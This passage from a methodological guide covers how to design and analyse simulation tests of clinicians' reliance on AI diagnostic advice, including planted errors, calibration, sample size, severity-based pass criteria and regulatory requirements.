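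Researchers should code escalation separately because a clinician who asks for senior help has neither caught the error nor acted on it alone. Suppose that 12 of the 30 clinicians who made harmful switches in the invented test also asked for senior help. The rate of harmful switches is 25% (30 of 120) if researchers ignore the requests and 15% (18 of 120) if they assume that seniors catch every error. If seniors catch five-sixths of the errors, as in the calculation for the sepsis study, 20 harmful switches remain and the rate is 17%. Reporting all three rates shows how the result depends on the assumption about seniors. Researchers should also count requests for help after right advice, in case some clinicians escalate almost everything.

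### Whether confidence matches accuracy

Clinicians are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. If they are 90% sure of each of 100 answers and 70 are right, they are overconfident by 20 percentage points. To measure calibration, researchers have to ask clinicians for a probability, because a confidence rating of 4 on a 5-point scale does not correspond to any particular accuracy.

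The Brier score measures the same thing for individual answers. It is the squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A clinician who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, so the score penalizes confident errors heavily.

Researchers should calculate calibration separately for each type of advice. Suppose clinicians are always 80% confident, and are right 95% of the time after correct advice and 50% of the time after misleading advice. If two-thirds of the advice is correct and the rest is misleading, they are right 80% of the time overall and look perfectly calibrated. But after misleading advice, when they most need to ask for help, they are overconfident by 30 points.

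### Why 600 answers are not 600 independent results

Basic statistical tests assume that every answer is independent. In the invented test, the answers may not be, because a cautious clinician may resist all four pieces of wrong advice, and one persuasive error may mislead almost everyone who sees it. The 30 harmful switches could come from 30 clinicians or from eight. If they come from eight, another group of 50 could easily give a very different result.

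A mixed-effects model takes this into account. A simple version for right-or-wrong answers is:

log-odds of a right answer = average + effect of the advice + this clinician's skill + this case's difficulty

The first two terms are fixed effects, which are the same for everyone. The last two are random effects, specifically random intercepts, which the model treats as samples from a wider population of clinicians and cases. Researchers can use the model's estimates of how much clinicians and cases vary to judge how far the results might apply to others.

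In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 32 clinicians to classify voice disorders from recordings and basic patient information. Each clinician assessed 25 patients, then reviewed those answers one to two weeks later with an AI's assessment. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%, as clinicians changed 99 wrong answers to correct ones and 43 correct answers to wrong ones.

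If the 800 pairs of answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain of 7 points would run from about 4 to 10. Hou and colleagues instead repeatedly resampled both clinicians and patients and got an interval of 1.7 to 13.5, about twice as wide. This kind of resampling tends to overstate the uncertainty somewhat, but treating the pairs as independent would have understated it.

Random intercepts alone may not be enough, because they allow some patients to be harder than others but treat the AI's effect as the same for all of them. In this study, accuracy rose by 14.7 points when the AI was right about the patient and fell by 8.7 points when it was wrong. Random slopes let the effect of the advice vary between clinicians and between cases. Rosbach and colleagues' model had a random intercept for each expert but none for each image, although all 28 experts judged the same 20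 images. Their results therefore apply more securely to other experts than to other images.

Radiologists call this a multi-reader multi-case study and have special methods for it. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used one of them, the Obuchowski–Rockette method, to measure how well readers separated cancers from harmless lumps. It used mixed-effects models for accuracy. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) cites newer options, including the US Food and Drug Administration's iMRMC software and Lee, Jang and Lee's 2026 method for yes-or-no tests.

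Researchers should also publish each clinician's answer to each case, without names. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of lung scan studies, could not account for the dependence because none of its studies reported the necessary data. Its confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

### How many clinicians and cases

Suppose a hospital wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 65% with no advice to 50% with misleading advice. Each clinician sees 12 cases, four with no advice, four with misleading advice and four with correct advice, and the advice rotates across the cases. A pilot suggests that the size of the fall varies between clinicians with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and between cases with a standard deviation of 15. The variance of the estimated fall is then approximately:

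0.10² / clinicians + 0.15² / cases + (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (4 × clinicians)

The last part is the chance variation in individual answers. The standard error is the square root of the total. An 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level requires a standard error of at most 15 / 2.8, or 5.4 percentage points.

The hospital needs about 130 clinicians if it has only 12 cases, but about 67 if it writes 24 and each clinician sees half of them. Writing another 12 cases is usually easier than recruiting another 60 clinicians. Recruiting more clinicians also can't compensate for having very few cases, because the variation between 12 cases adds 4.3 points to the standard error however many clinicians take part.

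Pilot estimates of these standard deviations are rough, so researchers should repeat the calculation with larger values. For complicated designs, they can simulate the study many times on a computer and count how often it detects the effect. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* describes such a simulation, based on a pilot and run with the free software simr.

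Image studies often use fewer readers and many more cases, because each reading is quick. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*, the protocol for a study of fractures on X-rays, calculated that 18 readers and 500 images would give an 85% chance of detecting a 10% difference in accuracy. Its estimates of variation came from an earlier study of collapsed lungs. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* quotes advice from the statisticians Hillis and Schartz to use at least four readers, and preferably more, if the results are to apply to other readers and cases.

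### Preregistration and comparisons by seniority

With three possible denominators, two ways to count escalation and two ways to score partial acceptance, researchers could report 12 rates of harmful switching from the same records. Preregistration, or publishing the analysis plan before collecting data, prevents them from choosing the most convenient rate afterwards. The plan should name one main measure and fix the cutoffs, exclusions and statistical model. It should also cover missing answers, which *QICOM* (2026) divides into skipped questions, cases the reader could not assess and entirely absent responses. Clinicians who never opened the advice should stay in the main analysis, since some users will also ignore the tool in clinical use.

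Researchers can still depart from the plan if they explain why. Küper and colleagues preregistered one large model of how personality and experience affect reliance, but it fitted the data poorly, so they replaced it with several smaller analyses. They reported the change, so readers can treat those results as more tentative.

Comparisons between junior and senior clinicians are usually among the weakest results. Suppose 10 of the 50 clinicians in the invented test are senior, and together they see 40 pieces of wrong advice. If they are initially right in 60% of those cases, a harmful switch is possible in only 24 trials. Six switches would give a rate of 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 47%, even if the trials were independent. Hou and colleagues had six trainees and six chief physicians, and rightly described such comparisons as exploratory.

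Dividing clinicians by their initial accuracy, as Campagner and colleagues did at the median, creates another problem. Low scorers start with more wrong answers, so they have more chances to change a wrong answer to a right one. They could improve more than high scorers without being any better at judging advice.

Researchers should also test the difference between groups directly, because a significant result in only one group does not show that the groups differ. Preferably, they should analyse experience in years rather than in two broad groups. Küper and colleagues analysed it both ways. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points among the 62 dermatologists with up to five years of experience and by 1.1 points among the other 161, a difference that was not significant. When experience was measured in years, more experienced dermatologists relied on the AI significantly less. But lower trust accounted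 for a decrease of only 0.001 in weight of advice per year, or 0.02 over a 20-year career.

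## From test results to a decision about clinical use

Suppose that in the invented test of 50 clinicians, harmful switches occur in 25% of the trials where they are possible, and helpful switches occur in 40% of the trials where those are possible. Supporters and sceptics of the AI will disagree about whether this is a success. The hospital can avoid the argument by deciding, before anyone sees the data, which results it would accept.

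### Pass criteria by severity of harm

The criteria should be strictest for the mistakes that could hurt patients most. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a "critical task" as one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all, as Fiala and Maiorana explain in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). A task can be critical even if people rarely get it wrong.

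In the 2016 edition of its guidance on human factors (how people use equipment), the FDA told manufacturers to define success for each task before testing and to consider rare situations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. The current edition, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, dates from August 2026, but Emergo by UL, a consultancy, reports that the core expectations have not changed.

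The table shows invented criteria and results. The first three rows concern the 74-year-old woman with pneumonia and heart failure, and the last covers all the cases.

| Possible harm | Behaviour in the test | Criterion set beforehand | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening | Gives a litre of fluid after the misleading message | Upper confidence limit of 5% or less | 2 of 100 clinicians (upper limit 7%) | Fail |
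| Serious | Drops a planned diuretic after the incomplete message | At most 10 points more often than without advice | 18 points more often | Fail |
| Minor | Orders an unnecessary scan that the AI suggested | At most 20% | 12% | Pass |
| Lost benefit | Accepts correct advice after a wrong initial answer | At least 30% | 40% | Pass |

The last criterion is necessary because a tool that everyone ignores would pass the other three. The life-threatening row uses the upper confidence limit because a low rate among 100 people may be due to chance. With 100 clinicians, the tool passes only if nobody gives the litre of fluid, since a single case would put the upper limit at 5.4%. The hospital therefore has to choose the pass threshold and the number of clinicians together.

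These limits are matters of judgement. A reasonable starting point is how often clinicians make the same mistake without the AI. The people who set the limits should include some who do not want the tool to succeed.

The FDA's 2016 guidance called for at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, which is enough to find problems but not to measure how common they are. If a screen misleads one user in ten, there is a 79% chance that it will mislead at least one of 15 participants (1 − 0.9¹⁵). But if all 15 perform perfectly, the true rate of mistakes could still be as high as 22%. The guidance relied instead on finding the cause of each mistake. A hospital should also look for causes, because two clinicians who gave the fluid for different reasons may need different remedies.

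A tool can also meet a criterion too easily, even one that researchers set in advance. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, proposed that biopsies could skip a second pathologist's review when an AI was confident they were cancerous. They required at least 99% of these confident predictions to be right. But they chose the confidence cutoff using the same patients on whom they reported the results, so the AI was almost bound to pass. All 172 biopsies that qualified were cancerous, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of about 2%, twice what the criterion allowed. The researchers rightly present the cutoff as a candidate for further testing.

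### Release, redesign, training, restriction or refusal

The invented tool failed two criteria, so the hospital should not release it yet, even if its average results are good. Redesign is usually the best remedy when the message itself causes the mistake. The developer could add "heart failure not assessed" to the incomplete message and block recommendations for large volumes of fluid in patients with known heart failure. A new group of clinicians would then test the revised messages. The 2016 guidance did not let manufacturers leave a harmful and fixable design flaw for a later version.

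Training is cheaper than redesign and easier to promise. But under the same guidance, a manufacturer whose users made mistakes on critical tasks could not simply offer more training or better instructions without supplying data showing that they worked. The rule is sensible because planted errors misled the doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues despite their AI training. People also forget what they learn, so the FDA wanted testing to take place an hour to a day or more after training.

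Restriction means releasing the tool only for some users, tasks or settings. Festor and colleagues, for example, suggest limits on junior doctors. Restricting by task is often easier to justify than restricting by user, because comparisons between groups of clinicians are usually imprecise. If clinicians catch wrong diagnoses but miss wrong doses, the hospital can turn off the dosing advice for everyone.

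Refusing clinical use is right when serious mistakes persist and nobody can find a practical way to reduce them, unless the benefits clearly outweigh the remaining risk. The FDA applied a similar test to what it called residual risk.

### Why the test's error rate is not the rate in practice

When researchers make a third or half of the advice wrong, the overall score is a poor guide to how clinicians would do with an AI that is wrong far less often. A short calculation can correct for this.

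Let *b* be clinicians' accuracy without advice, *g* the gain when the advice is right, *h* the loss when it is wrong, and *e* the share of advice that is wrong. Their accuracy with the AI is:

(1 − e)(b + g) + e(b − h) = b + (1 − e)g − eh

The net change is therefore (1 − e)g − eh. The gain equals the loss when e = g / (g + h), which is the break-even error rate.

In the earlier invented test without time pressure, clinicians got 65% of cases right without advice, 80% with correct advice and 50% with misleading advice. Both *g* and *h* are 15 points, so the break-even rate is 50%. The table also shows the effect of a 40-point loss from each error.

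| Share of advice that is wrong | Net change if h = 15 | Net change if h = 40 | Right answers lost per 1,000 cases if h = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | −12.5 points | 200 |
| 33% | +5 points | −3.3 points | 133 |
| 10% | +12 points | +9.5 points | 40 |
| 2% | +14.4 points | +13.9 points | 8 |

This AI appears worthless when half of its advice is wrong, but it would raise accuracy by 12 points if it were wrong in 10% of cases.

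The break-even rate can also make an AI look safer than it is. In the chest X-ray study by Lyell and colleagues, correct advice raised students' accuracy by 21 points and wrong advice lowered it by 11, so the break-even rate is 21/32, or 66%. No hospital would use an AI that was wrong two-thirds of the time, but the formula allows it because it weights every case equally. If a hospital considers losing a right answer to bad advice ten times as important as gaining one from good advice, it can multiply *h* by ten, which lowers the break-even rate to 21/131, or 16%.

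A more serious weakness is that *g* and *h* may change when errors become rare. Clinicians who see a mistake in half of cases may start to distrust the AI, which would make both figures too low. After hundreds of good recommendations, clinicians may stop checking, which would make the next error more harmful. The opening run of correct suggestions may have had this effect in Dratsch's mammography study.

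As the table shows, when only 2% of advice is wrong, a much larger *h* hardly changes the average but raises the number of patients harmed from 3 to 8 per 1,000. The hospital therefore cannot rely on the average to detect this danger and still needs a separate limit for life-threatening mistakes.

Researchers could test the effect directly by randomly assigning clinicians to a long series of cases in which either 5% or 50% of the advice is wrong, and ending both series with the same error in the same case. The study would need many clinicians because only each clinician's answer to that final case would count. Detecting a rise in harmful decisions from 25% to 40% would take about 150 clinicians in each group.

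### Natural errors in a lung pathology trial

The same paper by Guo and colleagues includes a randomised trial with no planted errors. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases with and without the AI, with at least four weeks between the two readings. Their accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 aided readings (2.3%).

| What happened when the AI was wrong | Count | Rate |
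|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis matched the AI's error | 93 of 120 | 77.5% |
| Pathologist had made a mistake without the AI too | 86 of 120 | 72% |
| Right answer without the AI became the AI's wrong answer | 12 of 34 | 35% |
| The same 12 changes as a share of all aided readings | 12 of 5,264 | 0.2% |

In 81 of the 93 readings behind the 77.5%, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so that figure is less alarming than it looks. The 0.2% is low mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. The 35% is the best guide to how pathologists respond to an AI error when they had been right without the AI, but it comes from only 34 readings. Some of the 12 changes from right to wrong may also be ordinary variation between two readings weeks apart, since pathologists went from right to wrong in 20 readings even when the AI was right.

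If we count all the changes in both directions, *g* was 8.8 points and *h* was 6.7, which gives a break-even error rate of about 57%. The AI's error rate was far below that, so the trial is good evidence that the AI helped these pathologists on these cases.

The study is weaker evidence about how much harm each AI error does. The 120 readings where the AI was wrong come from only 15 cases, each seen by all eight pathologists. Those cases were also unusually hard. Without the AI, pathologists were right in 28% of these readings, compared with 85% of the others, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy by at most 28 percentage points.

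Researchers, however, usually rotate planted errors across cases that many clinicians can solve. If the pathologists had seen planted errors in average cases and had abandoned 35% of their right answers, *h* would have been about 29 points instead of 6.7. That estimate may be too high, since errors in easy cases are easier to reject, but it shows why a planted test can exaggerate the average harm from a real AI's mistakes. A planted test can also show what would happen if the AI failed on a case that clinicians normally get right, as it might after a software fault or a change in the patients it is used for.

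The 2.3% also may not hold elsewhere. The trial was at one institution, and the model did worse in some tests at other hospitals. In surgical specimens, its score for distinguishing primary lung cancers from cancers that had spread to the lung fell by 0.09 at one hospital and 0.12 at another, on a discrimination scale of 0.5 to 1.

### Silent trials and supervised use

A hospital therefore needs to measure *e* on its own patients, and a silent trial can do this before anyone acts on the advice. Guo and colleagues ran a similar study on 1,357 consecutive patients, generating each prediction before the final diagnosis was known. Most results held up, but the model's score for predicting whether cancer had reached the lymph nodes fell from 0.975 in earlier testing to 0.849. The model wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients who had none, often because the main tumour looked aggressive.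 This kind of error is a good one to plant in the next simulation, because clinicians might find it plausible too.

Silent trials have to be large to rule out rare errors. As a rule of thumb, if no serious error occurs in *n* patients, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. It takes about 300 patients without a serious error to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

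The next step is live use by a few clinicians under supervision. They would record an initial answer before opening the advice. Before treatment went ahead, a senior colleague would review each case in which the clinician and the AI disagreed. The senior colleague should also review a random sample of cases in which they agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. The hospital should decide in advance what would stop the trial, such as one life-threatening decision that followed wrong advice.

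This stage can also show whether the simulation predicted real behaviour. The Danish study of family doctors checked vignettes against real prescribing, but not against real responses to wrong AI advice. A hospital could compare how often clinicians change their answer when the AI contradicts them in simulation and in practice. The comparison will take time because, if the AI is wrong in 4% of cases, 1,000 patients yield 40 errors, and clinicians may have been right beforehand in only half of them.

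DECIDE-AI, by Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, is a reporting guideline for this stage. Researchers who follow it report how often users agreed with the AI, why users departed from its advice, how the system changed during the study, and any errors or harm. The guideline covers what researchers disclose, so a study can follow it and still find that a tool is unsafe.

*Toward a responsible future* (Labkoff, Oladimeji and colleagues) recommends that systems used in routine care record the question put to the AI, its response, the time, and whether a clinician reviewed and agreed with it. It also calls for a national centre to collect reports of harm. A hospital should also record the clinician's initial answer, which the paper's list omits.

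### What regulators ask for

In the United States, under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, decision support software must meet four conditions to avoid being classed as a medical device. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from medical information, support a professional's judgement without replacing it, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

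A tool that reads the invented woman's X-ray is therefore a device. One that suggests diagnoses from her symptoms and blood results might not be, unless it is meant for urgent decisions. The FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to check the tool's reasoning in an emergency, and states that automation bias increases when action is urgent. The time-pressure studies described earlier support this less firmly than the guidance implies, but the caution seems reasonable when a mistake could kill a patient.

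According to the guidance, developers may also sometimes need usability testing to show that their software meets the fourth condition. Simulation is well suited to this because it lets developers observe whether users check the advice. The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues showed that people who are able to check advice do not always do so.

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it. Most such devices meet this condition, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Article 14, reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Developers must also enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of automation bias, which laws rarely mention by name. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the choice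 to name it in the Act.

The failure of general warnings in the trial by Kıyak and colleagues suggests that making users aware of automation bias is not enough. A developer could make them fully aware of it and still sell a tool that misleads them, and only a test of their decisions would reveal the problem.

High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If the hospital adds clinicians' initial and final answers to these logs, it can calculate switching rates in practice the same way it did in the simulation.

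These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The duties may change again, because a separate proposal from December 2025 would make the medical device rules the main framework and limit how far the AI Act applies.

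Neither the American guidance nor the AI Act sets a maximum rate of harmful switches, so a tool can be legal to sell and still fail a hospital's own criteria.

### When an update calls for a new test

Language models change often, and a hospital cannot repeat the whole simulation for every new version. The FDA's approach to a modified device depends largely on whether the change affects how people use it. Fiala and Maiorana give the example of software that detects lesions in the gut. If the manufacturer changes the detection algorithm but not the interface, users, training or labelling, it submits a short justification instead of a new user test.

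This makes sense for software that still draws a box around a lesion after an update, only more accurately. It fits a language model less well, because the model writes much of what the clinician sees. A new version can keep the same screen but produce more persuasive arguments, omit different facts or respond differently when challenged, as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did in the study by Lopez and colleagues.

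A more accurate version of an AI tool can also be more dangerous. Suppose that, per 1,000 patients, the old version leads clinicians to make 15 mistakes they would not have made without it, one of them in a life-threatening situation. The new version leads to only six such mistakes, but three are in life-threatening situations.

| Change | Check without clinicians | New test with clinicians? |
|---|---|---|
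| Technical maintenance | Confirm that the answers are the same | No, if they are |
| New model version, same screen | Run saved cases and recent patients through both versions | Yes, if errors are more severe, more persuasive or of a new kind |
| New wording, explanations or confidence scores | Check that each message is accurate and complete | Yes, for the affected messages |
| Advice appears at a different moment | Check that it appears when intended | Yes |
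| New users or a busier department | Run the AI silently on that department's patients | Yes, with those users |

The new test can be small if it concentrates on what changed. It should use clinicians who did not take part before, or new cases with different errors, because clinicians who were debriefed will remember the old errors. The hospital's contract should require the supplier to announce updates in advance and keep the old version available until the checks are complete.
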